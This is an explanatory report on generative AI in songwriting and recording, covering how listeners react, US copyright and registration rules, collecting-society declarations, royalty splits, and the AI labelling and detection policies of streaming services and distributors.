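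Wu and Holmes suggest that people hear less intention behind music they attribute to AI, and participants' ratings supported this. They mention lower perceived effort as another possible cause but didn't measure it. McGuire found that people believed creators who worked with AI had put in less effort, though they didn't reliably rate the work lower. A listener may therefore still enjoy a song while thinking less of the person who made it.

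Listeners' existing opinions of AI also matter. Stammer and colleagues played AI-generated music to 178 people and found that their general attitude towards AI was the best predictor of how much they liked the music and how strongly they responded to it. A singer who discloses AI use could therefore lose very few listeners or a good part of her audience, depending on who her fans are.

Most of these experiments reveal the music's origin before or while people listen, but listeners who find out about hidden AI use have usually heard the song many times. The closest study in Stammer and colleagues' review is by Tubadji and colleagues (2021), who had people rate the same pieces before and after learning who had composed them. Participants rated the AI pieces lower afterwards, but they had only just heard them and might have reacted differently to a song they had danced to at a wedding.

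### What people play

Fully AI-generated tracks' share of streams on Deezer has grown from about 0.5 percent in November 2025, but it was still below 3 percent in 2026, and most of those streams were fraudulent. These figures are weak evidence that people reject AI music. Deezer excludes fully generated tracks from its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, so few people come across them. Most also have no label, tour or fan base behind them, and human songs with no promotion don't attract many listeners either.

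Some AI acts have found an audience. Schomer counted 117 million American streams by late February 2026 for Xania Monet, an artificial singer whose lyrics come from the poet Telisha Jones, and 71 million for the country act Breaking Rust. Schomer considers this level of activity roughly normal for an emerging artist. Jones has spoken publicly about using Suno, so disclosure didn't prevent Monet from attracting listeners, though she might have had more without it.

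People can act on their dislike of AI music only if they know they are hearing it. In Deezer's survey, 58 percent of streaming users believed their service had never recommended fully AI-generated music to them, and another 25 percent weren't sure. By October 2026, more than half of the people joining Deezer had at least one track in their playlists that Deezer's detector classified as fully AI-generated. Many of them presumably chose those songs without knowing AI had made them.

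A better test would compare how often people play a song before and after a streaming service labels it. None of the studies cited here does this. Such a test may soon be easier, because Apple Music told its partners in August 2026 that "Made With AI" labels would appear later in the year, according to Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026). The closest case so far is "RUBBERZ". The accusations against Flexin clearly didn't make the song fail, and the argument may even have helped publicise it.

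### A famous singer and a partly generated song

None of the experiments cited here tests the case raised in Rolling Stone's report, in which listeners learn that a singer they already like used AI for part of a song. The label experiments use unknown or invented composers, and the label usually applies to the whole piece. Wu and Holmes call for research on music that people make together with AI.

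The experiment in which Hans Zimmer's reputation didn't protect him comes closest, but its participants weren't necessarily his fans. A film composer's audience also rarely hears his voice, and a singer's voice is much of what her fans pay for.

Carnegie Mellon University's *As AI-Generated Music Advances, Humans Still Lead in Creativity, CMU Research Finds* describes a study of people who composed with help from AI. Listeners judged their music less creative, and it was slower and had fewer notes. This suggests that AI assistance can change the music itself, but it doesn't show how fans would respond if a star admitted using it. Malay Mail (2025) reported a poll in which just over half of Americans were willing to listen to AI music even if their favourite artist had produced it. Unlike the experiments, the poll asked about a favourite artist, but it covered AI music in general, so people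 who object to a generated lead vocal and people who object to a generated tambourine could both have said no.

A useful experiment would play an established singer's unreleased song to her fans, telling some that no AI was involved and others that AI had made the demo, the backing vocals or the lead vocal. Researchers could then track whether the fans replayed the song, shared it or bought a ticket. Attachment to the singer might reduce the penalty for using AI, particularly for a demo. It might also increase the penalty if fans found out later, since Schomer suggests that people may feel deceived even by a song they enjoyed.

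## What does undeclared AI use do to credits, copyright and pay?

A songwriter who hides her use of an AI generator hides it from more than her fans. Her co-writers, her publisher, the US Copyright Office and the society that collects her royalties all rely on what she tells them about who wrote the song. In the United States, who actually wrote it also determines how much of the song anyone can own.

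### The human authorship rule

US copyright protects only what a human has created. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies this rule to generative AI. Using AI as an assistive tool doesn't affect copyright protection. If a work mixes human and generated material, copyright covers the human part, including any creative selection, arrangement or editing of the AI's output. It doesn't cover generated material if the person contributed only a prompt. The Office decides each case on its facts, and by January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works that contained some AI-generated material.

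The rule about prompts comes from older disputes over who counts as an author. Courts have long held that the author is the person who turns an idea into a fixed expression, so a client who commissions a sculpture and offers detailed suggestions is not its author. The Office treats the person who writes a prompt like that client. To illustrate this, it prompted Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. Gemini filled in the breed and pose, left out the detailed wood the prompt requested, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture. Universal Music made the same argument about songs, comparing a person who prompts a music generator to one who asks a musician for a pretty love song and then pretends to have co-written it.

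The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed. They told the U.S. Copyright Office that a person should count as the author of an AI output if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect their own conception. A publishers' association compared a user who keeps revising a prompt to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until the picture is right. The Office replied that the painter controls every dab, while a user who revises a prompt is only rolling the dice again. It said choosing the best result isn't authorship either. Another professor, Daniel Gervais, argued that a person who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset doesn't become its author by finding one.

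The two sides disagree about whether the user must control how her idea is carried out or only needs a result that matches what she had in mind. The Office's answer is convincing for a user who types a genre and accepts what comes back, but less so for a producer who rebuilds a track section by section, which Suno's current models allow. Those models are newer than the report, and the Office had said it might reach a different conclusion if users gained more control.

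Many songwriters upload their own audio as well as typing a prompt, which gives them a stronger claim to copyright. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a face with roses by hand and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic image. The US Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing that were still visible in the result, but not the realistic skin, petals and lighting. Similarly, if a writer uploads a voice memo of her song to Suno and a generated band plays it back, the words and melody are still hers.

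The best-known court case doesn't settle how much a songwriter must contribute to hold copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, naming his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court can still consider the question in a later case. Because Thaler had said that the machine made the picture on its own, the courts didn't have to decide whether he could have held copyright if he had drawn part of it.

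### What a registration must disclose

A song has copyright as soon as someone writes it down or records it, but the owner of an American song generally needs to register it before suing anyone for copying it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) says applicants have a duty to disclose AI-generated content. They must exclude anything more than trivial that AI generated from their claim, and briefly describe what the human author contributed. They shouldn't list the AI or the company behind it as an author.

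Staff explained what "trivial" means in the U.S. Copyright Office's webinar *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023). An applicant must disclose the AI's contribution if it would have been creative enough for its own copyright had a human made it.

One of their invented examples is close to songwriting. A children's author who writes in rhyming couplets gets stuck six or seven times, and each time AI gives him two lines that rhyme with his. He must disclose this, though "some text generated by AI" is enough detail. An author who uses AI to brainstorm names and plot points but writes the whole book herself doesn't have to disclose anything. Neither does a record company that uses AI to isolate Elvis Presley's voice on an old recording and remove the noise.

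Under this test, a verse or a chorus melody from Suno would need disclosure, but the single minor chord that Suno gave the songwriter in the RealClearBooks essay almost certainly would not. Cases in between are hard to judge, and the Office declined to set a threshold in words or notes.

The Copyright Office receives about half a million applications a year and normally accepts what they say, so the system depends on applicants' honesty. The applicant for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* didn't mention that AI had generated the pictures, and the Office registered the whole book. It asked questions only after she announced the registration on social media. It then cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one, covering the text and the arrangement of text and images. A songwriter who never mentions using Suno is unlikely to attract the same attention.

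If the Copyright Office finds out that a songwriter concealed her use of AI, it can cancel her registration. In a lawsuit over copying, a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. The second condition probably protects many songwriters. If a songwriter wrote the words and melody herself but concealed an AI-generated guitar riff, the Office would still have registered her contribution, excluding the riff, had she declared it. If software wrote the entire song, the Office would have refused an honest application, so she could lose her case.

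Even if the registration survives, it doesn't give the songwriter any rights in the AI-generated parts. This matters most if she sues somebody for copying her song, because the defendant's lawyers can demand her project files and ask how she made it. She may then have to reveal AI use that she has hidden from the public for years.

### One song, two recordings

Suppose a songwriter writes words, a melody and chords, and sings the song into her phone. She uploads the voice memo to Suno, which returns a finished track with an artificial singer, a generated band and a guitar riff she didn't write. The table shows what copyright would probably cover if she released that track, and if she had a band re-record the song.

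| Part of the song | If she releases Suno's track | If a band re-records it |
|---|---|---|
| Her words and melody | Covered, as part of the composition | Covered, as part of the composition |
| The riff that Suno added | Not covered | Not covered, even if a guitarist plays it |
| The singing and playing | Not covered | Covered, as a new sound recording |

The songwriter can register the composition by submitting her voice memo, which contains nothing generated by AI. The U.S. Copyright Office recommends registering the human version first for this reason. Its example is a book written in Spanish and translated into English with AI. The translation has no copyright, but anyone who copies it is also copying the Spanish book, and the author can sue over that. Similarly, anyone who copies Suno's track with the singing on it also copies the songwriter's words and melody.

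Her claim to the sound recording is weaker. If she applied to register Suno's track as a recording, she would have to exclude the singing and the playing, and unless she had edited the audio creatively, she would have nothing left to claim. If another producer took eight bars of the generated drums, she would have no copyright to enforce against him. The songwriter in the RealClearBooks essay, who sang over Suno's band, would have a copyright in the vocal and perhaps in the way the track combined two versions.

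When a band re-records the song, the singer, players and producer create a new sound recording that a label can own as usual. The riff is still unprotected, although the guitarist may have a claim to any substantial changes he makes. An undisclosed AI demo therefore does little harm to the copyright in the release, as long as a person wrote the song.

It is unclear whether Lauren Christy or the AI generator wrote the melody. If the generator did, copyright would cover little beyond her lyrics, because thousands of songs share the same chord progressions. Another writer could put new words to the tune, and the star who recorded Christy's version might have no way to stop that writer.

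Suno's contract assigns the company's rights in a song to paying subscribers but doesn't promise that any copyright exists, according to Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don’t Grant Copyright* (2026), a guest column by Hunter Hillman of the technology company Daydream. Hillman concludes that Suno "remains the author" of whatever it generates. This seems wrong under US law, since a contract can't create a copyright in music that no human wrote. He argues more convincingly that a prompt followed by a finished file leaves no record of creative decisions, so a user who did contribute something may struggle to prove it.

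### What collecting societies ask

ASCAP and BMI in the United States and SOCAN in Canada collect money for songwriters when their compositions are performed in public, including on radio, on streaming services and by bands in bars. On 28 October 2025, the three societies announced that they accept compositions that combine AI-generated music with human authorship, but refuse those made entirely by AI (SOCAN, 2025). The announcement doesn't describe a common form on which members must list the AI-generated parts.

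BMI's *Work Registration Terms and Conditions* require members to warrant that a natural person wrote or co-wrote the song, that it is eligible for US copyright, and that everything they have submitted is truthful and complete. Members don't have to say which AI tool they used or what it did. If they make false or misleading statements, BMI can suspend their royalties, take back money it has already paid, remove the song or end their membership.

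BMI's terms also allow it to pay only a percentage of the normal amount for a song based on a tune that is out of copyright, but they contain no similar reduction for a song with an AI-generated tune. A lyricist who gets her melody from Suno could apparently collect royalties on the whole song, even though copyright covers only the words.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which pays American songwriters and publishers for streams and downloads of their compositions, also refuses songs generated entirely by AI. But the MLC says it doesn't judge whether a song has enough human authorship, and refers members to the Copyright Office's guidance or a lawyer. Members must in effect decide this difficult legal question about their own songs, and they earn nothing from a song if they decide it lacks enough human authorship.

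South Korea took a much stricter approach for sixteen months. From March 2025, the Korean Music Copyright Association (KOMCA) required writers to declare that AI had made a "0%" contribution. Complete Music Update (2025) reported that any use of AI disqualified a song, even a chord suggestion from a writer's software.

KOMCA dropped this rule on 3 August 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *South Korea’s KOMCA ends ban on AI-assisted songs* (2026). It now accepts AI-assisted songs if a human made a "substantial and leading" contribution to the melody, lyrics, structure or arrangement. Members must state which parts involved AI, name the tools and describe what they did themselves. They must also confirm that the song didn't come from a prompt alone. KOMCA recommends keeping project files, earlier versions and records of prompts, and gives members 30 days to respond if it asks for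 evidence. If a declaration is false, it can withhold royalties, recover past payments and end the member's contract. It also plans a penalty of up to three times the amount wrongly paid if the falsehood was deliberate or grossly negligent.

The change followed a government audit in March 2026. Auditors examined 8,540 songs by 29 writers and judged that 60.9 percent were probably composed with help from AI. This figure doesn't describe Korean songwriters in general, because the auditors chose people who had each submitted more than 200 works in 2024. If the songs they examined also date from that year, they predate the ban and aren't evidence that anyone broke it. Music Business Worldwide doesn't say how the auditors identified AI, and KOMCA argued that no technology could do so with certainty.

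KOMCA's new rule still depends on self-declaration, but it gives writers less reason to lie. Under the ban, a writer who admitted using a chord tool lost all her KOMCA royalties on that song. Now she can admit it and still be paid. Writers are also less likely to answer KOMCA's new questions falsely by mistake than BMI's. A KOMCA member who leaves Suno off a list of the tools she used would find it hard to claim she misunderstood, whereas a BMI member might sincerely misjudge whether her song is eligible for copyright.

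### How the money moves

Michelle Lewis, a songwriters' advocate, told Rolling Stone that writers like working alone with AI because they keep the whole copyright and don't pay a producer. These savings are separate and differ greatly in size. The next table uses an invented song that earns its writers $60,000 in royalties after the publishers' share.

| How they make the song | Main songwriter | Co-writer | Producer |
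|---|---|---|---|
| Two writers and a producer, equal shares | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Two writers, who pay $500 for a demo | $29,750 | $29,750 | $500 |
| Two writers, with an AI demo | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| One writer, with an AI generator | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |

The table leaves out the cost of a Suno subscription. Replacing a demo producer who works for a flat fee leaves each writer only $250 better off. Replacing a co-writer and a producer who would both have held shares leaves the remaining writer $40,000 better off. On a successful song, almost all the benefit Lewis describes comes from splitting the money among fewer people.

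However, most songs earn nothing, which reverses the comparison. If a songwriter writes 200 songs a year and one earns $60,000, the average is $300 a song. Owning all of each song instead of a third is then worth an extra $200 a song on average, while avoiding a $500 demo saves $500 a song. For a writer who pays for her own demos and rarely gets a song recorded, the cheap demo matters more than the larger share.

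Hiding AI use from co-writers can also shift money from them to the writer who used it. Suppose three writers agree to split the same $60,000 equally, and one of them contributes only a chorus melody that he secretly got from Suno. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that US courts require a joint author to contribute something copyrightable, so he may not legally be an author of the song. He still receives $20,000 under the agreement. His co-writers have unknowingly given up a third of the money for a melody that none of them owns.

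Readers can't tell from the songwriting credits that a song used AI. An AI generator can't be an author, so a songwriter who writes the words and melody and has Suno do the rest can truthfully be listed as the only writer. The recording credits are more revealing if someone fills them in, because they should name a drummer and a singer, and this recording has neither. But people don't normally publish recording credits for a demo.

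### Work that has disappeared

The money songwriters save by using AI used to go to people such as studio assistants and demo players, who now get less work. Rolling Stone also found that the market for stock and production music was practically "toast", according to The Decoder. Production music is ready-made background music that smaller television productions license cheaply. Lewis also writes for children's animation, which she called "low-hanging fruit" for AI, and she said that overall "no one's working".

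The evidence for these losses is testimony from people who know the business. Their explanation is plausible, since a Suno demo already has drums, guitar and vocals. But The Decoder gives no figures for lost sessions or fees, or for the number of musicians affected, and it doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as smaller television budgets or the growth of home recording. Lewis's remark may accurately describe her friends' year, but it doesn't show how much work the industry as a whole has lost.

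The savings that songwriters report don't measure how much work producers have lost. Maggie Reaves writes about 200 songs a year and never paid for demos of all of them. If she used to pay for 20 demos a year at $500 each, producers lost $10,000 a year when she switched to Suno, and the other 180 or so AI demos are recordings that nobody would have paid for.

Some AI demos may lead to paid work. At the Suno camp in Hollywood, string players and a drummer replaced most of the generated parts, and Joe Nichols's band recorded "Say La V" after he heard the AI demo. But those jobs don't always go to the people who lost demo work. A leading session guitarist can still play on the release after losing the demo, but a young singer who earned her living from demos may have no other way into the studio.

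Counts of demo sessions before and after 2024 would be much better evidence, especially if they separated demos from sessions for commercial releases. So would the earnings of production-music composers over the same years.

### The sample with nobody to pay

When a hip-hop producer samples a few seconds of a 1968 soul record, the owners of the recording and of the composition can both ask for money. Suppose they want $5,000 and 40 percent of the new composition. If the new song earns its writers and publishers $60,000, the owners of the old song get $24,000, and the sample costs $29,000 in total. BMI requires all the parties to agree on the percentages and can ask for a copy of the licence.

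A producer who has Suno generate something that sounds like 1968 pays none of this and has no licence to show anyone. If Young Guru is right that more than half of sample-based hip-hop now uses generated samples, the owners of old records have lost considerable income. The musicians on those records may have lost less, since session players often worked for a flat fee and had no share. But a real sample can lead a listener back to the drummer who played on it, and producers who didn't want to pay for one often hired musicians to play something similar. A generated sample has no original drummer for listeners to discover, and it also replaces the musicians hired to imitate old records.

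The producer also gets less protection for his money. The music publisher Eric Olson liked generated samples partly because nobody else could already have used the same one, but anyone can use it after the song comes out. If the loop plays alone for four bars at the start, another producer could probably copy those bars without permission, because no human performed or composed them. The first producer would have a better claim if he had cut the loop into pieces and rearranged them creatively, but that claim would cover only his arrangement.

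In Hypebot's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026), the commentator Chris Castle rejects the comparison between AI-generated samples and those of the early 1990s, when producers sampled freely and the industry later worked out how to clear the rights. A producer can find and pay the owners of a traditional sample, but Castle argues that nobody outside Suno can tell which recordings influenced one of its tracks or who might have a claim.

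He is right that the sources are hard to trace, but influence alone doesn't usually require a licence. Musicians have always imitated the sound of old records, and US law allows this if they don't copy the recording or the composition. The danger is that a generated loop might reproduce a recognisable melody. Unlike a producer who samples vinyl and knows which record he has used, someone using a generator might copy an obscure single he has never heard, and not know until its publisher contacts him.

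On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled that the AI music generator Suno had infringed copyright by training on songs represented by GEMA, the German collecting society, according to Music Business Worldwide. The court ordered Suno to stop reproducing the songs and to pay damages, and Suno said it would appeal. The judgment doesn't make Suno's users liable, but it could still worry a lawyer who has to approve a track for release.

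### Publishers and music supervisors

Inaccurate credits most directly harm publishers and music supervisors, because they make promises about songs to other people. A music supervisor chooses and licenses music for films, television, advertisements or games. She needs separate licences for the composition and the recording, and she needs to know the chain of title, the documented line of ownership from the people who made the music to the people licensing it. The production relies on her work when it buys insurance against copyright claims.

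According to Hypebot, supervisors are receiving more AI-generated tracks, and sellers disclose only some of them as AI. Castle says sellers misrepresent most of the rest or supply them under aliases, invented artist profiles or the names of generic music libraries. He offers no figures, and he is a fierce critic of AI companies who calls their training theft. His account mainly concerns suppliers of generated tracks. A famous songwriter with a real publisher would raise less suspicion, so her undeclared use could be harder to notice.

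Suppose the songwriter in the first table released Suno's track and told her publisher that a band had played on it, and a car company wants it for an advertisement. The licence for the composition is sound because she wrote the words and melody, but the licence for the recording may be worthless because there may be no copyright in it to license. If the car company has paid for exclusive use, it might find that a competitor is free to use the guitar riff from the introduction.

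By then several people have repeated the songwriter's statement in good faith. The publisher has promised the supervisor that the rights are in order, the supervisor has told the car company, and the car company may have told its insurer. If the truth comes out, each can demand compensation from whoever misinformed them, until the claim reaches the songwriter, whose share of the fee might not cover the legal costs.

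She could have avoided this by telling her publisher, but not the public, about Suno before anybody signed. The publisher could then have hired a singer and a band to re-record the song, and the car company would have had a recording that somebody owned.

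## What do streaming services ask artists to declare?

In 2026 the big streaming services began collecting information about AI use, which the songwriter in the last example kept from her publisher. They ask the label or distributor that delivers the recording rather than the songwriter, and that company knows only what other people have told it.

### How a declaration travels

Suppose a producer puts an AI-generated choir in a chorus. For listeners to learn about it, the producer has to tell the artist or her label, and somebody has to declare the use of AI in the metadata. A distributor then sends the audio and metadata to each streaming service, though large labels may deliver directly. The service then has to display the declaration where listeners will look.

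DDEX, an industry body, sets data formats for delivering songs to streaming services. A DDEX message has separate fields for the title, each contributor and each contributor's role, so a distributor can describe a song once and send the description to many services. AI use needs its own field because a service's software can't do much with a remark typed into a field meant for something else. In September 2025, Spotify said it would support a DDEX standard for declaring AI-generated vocals, AI-generated instruments and the use of AI in post-production. DDEX doesn't check whether the supplier's declarations are true.

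Information about AI use can get lost at any step. The producer may keep quiet for fear of a backlash, or the artist may have bought the beat without knowing how the producer made it. The distributor's form may have only a yes-or-no box for AI use, which doesn't tell Spotify whether the vocals or the drums were generated. Even if nobody lies, when four people or companies in a row each pass the information on 80 percent of the time, it reaches the listener only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴).

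The route is longer for people who write songs for others. If the star who liked Lauren Christy's demo recorded the song, the star's label would deliver the recording. The label would know who sang and played at the session, but would have to rely on Christy or her publisher to learn whether software had written any of the melody.

### Apple's tags

Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* reports that on 4 March 2026 Apple Music told labels and distributors about four Transparency Tags. The Track tag means AI generated a "material portion" of the sound recording. The Composition tag covers AI-generated lyrics and other parts of the composition. The other two tags are for artwork and music videos. A label or distributor can use several tags at once.

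Apple's tags treat the recording and the composition separately, so a record label can declare that software wrote a melody even if people performed every note. This makes the tags more useful for disclosing AI use in songwriting than a rule that covers only audio.

But Apple doesn't define a material portion. It leaves the decision to suppliers, as it does with genres and credits. Labels have more reason to hide AI use than to misstate a genre, because admitting to AI may lose them listeners. Even honest labels could disagree about whether a two-bar soul loop that repeats for the whole song is material, though replacing one word in a Teddy Swims vocal surely isn't.

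The tags were optional at first. Apple's technical specification stated that if a supplier left them out, "none is assumed". Music Business Worldwide found no visible way of enforcing or cross-checking them.

On 20 August Apple told suppliers that it would require the tags whenever AI had created a material portion of the content. This includes tracks "primarily derived" from generative AI services (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). Apple also said it would show the tags to users as "Made With AI" labels later in the year (Mendes, 2026, *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content*). The label had probably not launched by 24 November, when Boles (2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*) still described it as something Apple was moving towards.

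Making AI tags mandatory gives record labels a clear duty to disclose, but showing the tags to listeners gives them a stronger reason to avoid tagging. While the tags were only metadata, a record label could use them without fans finding out. Once the tags are public, a record label that discloses AI use risks losing trust, as researchers have found happens when people disclose it.

Apple may be able to catch some missing tags. It says that fully generated music makes up more than a third of monthly uploads and less than 0.5 percent of listening. It probably couldn't have learned this from optional tags, so it presumably has some kind of detector. A detector would help Apple find untagged tracks that are fully generated, but would be much less useful for a hit with one generated instrument.

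The public label could also mislead people. Apple plans to use "Made With AI" for all four categories, so an album that humans wrote and performed could carry the label because its cover used AI. The risk depends on where Apple puts the label and whether the label identifies the part that AI made.

### Spotify's credits and persona badge

Spotify began testing AI Credits on 16 April 2026 with a limited group of suppliers. Its guidance lets them send an AI credit for "any role that was fully AI-generated", such as lyricist, vocalist, instrumentalist or producer. Each credit belongs to a particular contributor and role, so a listener could learn that software played the bass while a person sang, which Apple's Track tag alone wouldn't show.

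Disclosure is optional, and Spotify advises suppliers to ask artists about AI in a "neutral and supportive tone". It also recommends a fixed indicator for each role, with no space for free text. A songwriter therefore couldn't explain that Suno suggested a melody and she rewrote it.

The word "fully" excludes much professional use of AI. If a songwriter writes the verses and takes the chorus lyrics from a generator, the lyricist's role is only partly generated. "RUBBERZ" is a harder case. If Fenix Flexin's real voice is under the generated one, as the producer Medasin concluded, Flexin's label could argue that the vocalist's role wasn't fully generated, so no AI credit applied. Any singer who sang quietly along with a generated vocal could make the same argument.

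Listeners can easily miss even a declared credit because, during the test, Spotify shows AI Credits only on mobile devices, in the song credits and the Now Playing view. They don't appear on artist profiles or as labels on tracks. Suppliers can add credits when they redeliver an old recording, but Spotify doesn't require them to update their existing catalogue.

YouTube Music began adding an AI label to its player in October, according to Li (2026) in *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, reports that YouTube requires uploaders to disclose AI use, while Amazon Music has systems against impersonation, spam and deception but no other explicit policy on AI music.

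In August 2026 Spotify also announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that don't represent a real person. Giella quotes the company as saying that listeners dislike finding "an artist profile that seems human" and later learning that AI generated the persona. The badge describes the artist's identity, not how the recordings were made, so a human star could release a song with an AI-generated lead vocal and never receive it.

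### A common pair of labels

A distributor that sends a song to both Apple and Spotify has to answer a different set of questions for each. On 10 July 2026, eight organisations proposed a simpler system for the whole industry. They are the record label associations IFPI, RIAA, A2IM, WIN and IMPALA, the Grammys, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, and the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that promotes human creativity.

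Their proposal, IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026), has two voluntary labels for sound recordings:

- "AI-Generated" means that generative AI produced all or the primary portion of the recording's creative elements. Examples are a generated lead vocal, a generated key instrumental performance and music made entirely from a prompt.
- "AI-Assisted" means that humans substantially created the recording and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments, but generative AI produced some expressive elements.

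Smithsonian magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* describes the suggested icons, an upper-case "AI" for generated recordings and a lower-case "ai" for assisted ones. The "AI-Assisted" label doesn't cover purely assistive uses of AI. For example, a recording on which the producer used AI only to remove hiss would need neither label, because it would have no generated expressive element to declare.

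These definitions are clearer than Apple's "material portion", because a producer usually knows who sang the lead. But they would give Jack Tempchin's *Magic Mirror*, with songs he wrote himself, the same "AI-Generated" label as a track somebody made by typing "sad piano ballad". A song with a human singer and band could also get the label if its only generated part was a memorable guitar riff. The proposal doesn't define a key performance, so producers could still disagree about whether a riff or a loop counts.

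The labels don't cover lyrics or composition "at this point", which is the bigger omission for songwriters. If software wrote the words and melody and people performed them, the recording would need no label. This may be partly because none of the eight sponsors mainly represents songwriters or publishers. It is also easier to establish who played a guitar part than who came up with a melody.

Harvey Mason Jr. supported the proposal as chief executive of the Grammys. He had said that every producer and songwriter he works with uses AI. If he meant AI generators, and their output stays in the recordings, much of new pop and R&B would carry one of the two labels. The labels might then have less stigma, because they would not single anybody out.

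Suno replied that transparency is important and pointed to its work on watermarks and audio fingerprints, which can help identify its output. It also argued that artists, rights holders, distributors and streaming services should decide together how to show AI use to listeners. The Digital Media Association, which represents several of the largest streaming companies, stressed that the people who create, own and distribute music need to provide accurate metadata, and named DDEX as a partner in that work. As of 13 July, no major service had announced plans to adopt the labels, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026).

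### Services that detect or remove generated tracks

Deezer uses a detector to find fully generated tracks instead of waiting for artists to declare them. It labels these tracks, keeps them out of recommendations, and plans to let users hide them from search by the end of 2026, Boles reports. Deezer has begun licensing the detector to others, and the French collecting society Sacem was among the first to try it. Qobuz, a smaller streaming service, also labels AI music and doesn't recommend it, according to Giella.

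Bandcamp, where fans buy music from artists, went further in January 2026 and banned music made wholly or substantially by AI. The word "substantially" could cover many tracks that combine human and AI work. A track with a human singer over an AI-generated band might be allowed on Deezer but not on Bandcamp.

On 29 June, Tidal announced that it would label wholly AI-generated recordings and stop paying royalties on them, but it still accepted them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. On 24 November, it announced that from 9 December it would remove these recordings and reject new ones. Recordings made partly with AI can stay.

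Tidal says 43 percent of the tracks it received in the previous 90 days were wholly generated by AI, close to Deezer's figure for April. The share passed 60 percent on 6 November. Tidal had already labeled about 27 million tracks, or 6.3 percent of its catalogue, and attributed 94 percent of them to Suno. Robert Andersen, who runs Tidal at Block, expects to delete 29 million tracks and turn away 80,000 to 85,000 a day. Boles found no explanation for the difference between the 27 million tracks labeled and the 29 million to be deleted, though tracks that arrive in the two weeks before the ban could account for a little over a million of it.

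Andersen defends the ban partly by pointing out that 96 percent of the labeled tracks had no streams in the last three months. Tidal also says that authentic music gets "buried" under so many uploads (Landymore, 2026, *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*). The ban will therefore remove very little that subscribers play, though about a million labeled tracks did have at least one stream. The 96 percent figure, like Deezer's streaming figures, is weak evidence that people reject generated music, especially without a matching figure for human recordings.

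From 9 December, a musician whose track Tidal wrongly labels as AI could lose the release, whereas in the summer she would have lost only royalties. Tidal uses a detector from the French company Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive puts the detector's false-positive rate below 0.02 percent. If 27 million tracks are 6.3 percent of the catalogue, there are about 400 million others. At a rate of 0.02 percent, Tidal would wrongly flag 80,000 human recordings among them, and about 22 more a day among new deliveries. That rate is the vendor's own figure, and other detectors have done much worse on unfamiliar music.

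Hybrid tracks are at greater risk, although Tidal's rules allow them. In the experiments by Rigaud and colleagues, Deezer's detector classified nearly every song with a real singer over AI-generated backing as fully generated. Tidal uses a different detector, which may do better. But Tidal's *AI Policy*, as it stood in August, invited appeals from people who "did not use AI to create the recording". The songwriter in the RealClearBooks essay, who sang over backing generated by Suno, couldn't truthfully say that. GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026), published after the ban was announced, similarly describes the appeal as a route for artists who made a recording without AI.

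Tidal also tells distributors to stop delivering wholly generated tracks, and will reject any whose metadata identifies them that way. This discourages uploaders from declaring such tracks, since a declared track will be rejected but an undeclared one may get past the detector. Tidal therefore can't rely on declarations to enforce the ban.

### What distributors accept

Independent artists may have to answer questions about AI before a streaming service receives their songs. The distributor MusicHub rejects recordings that break its AI policy, but acknowledges that "false detections are possible" and lets artists appeal. The appeal includes filling in an AI usage disclosure form. Artists have seven days to start it, so one who misses the rejection email could lose the chance to appeal.

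Another distributor, Madverse, accepts AI-assisted music if a human artist remains "the creative force" behind it. The artist must have used a paid version of an approved service such as Suno, Udio or ElevenLabs. This rule is mainly about permission to release the music, since Suno assigns its rights in a song only to paying subscribers. A producer with a subscription could satisfy it without telling the public they had used AI.

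The dance music store Traxsource labels AI-assisted tracks instead of removing them. Traxsource's *The AI policy and Labeling* calls detection "an imperfect science." The store promises a way to dispute labels but was still working out the details.

Distributors differ in what AI help they allow, so an artist who switches to a new one may find that it rejects a song her old one accepted. A hit songwriter usually doesn't have to deal with these rules, because the performer's label arranges delivery.

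### The rules applied to professional use

The table shows how the main rules apply to the four kinds of professional use if suppliers answer honestly and Deezer's and Tidal's detectors make no mistakes. The proposed labels and Spotify's credits are voluntary.

| Use of the generator | Apple Music | Spotify | Proposed industry labels | Deezer and Tidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo of a human song, which musicians re-record | No tag | No credit | No label | No action |
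| Generated retro sample in a human track | Track tag if the supplier considers it material | Credit only if a whole role is generated | "AI-Assisted", or "AI-Generated" if it is a key performance | No action |
| Generated vocals or instruments in the release | Track tag if material, as a lead vocal surely is | Credit for each fully generated role | "AI-Generated" for a lead vocal or key instrument, otherwise "AI-Assisted" | Label on Deezer, removal from Tidal, but only if the whole recording is generated |
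| Help with lyrics or melody, performed by people | Composition tag if material | Credit if a whole role, such as lyricist, is generated | No label | No action |

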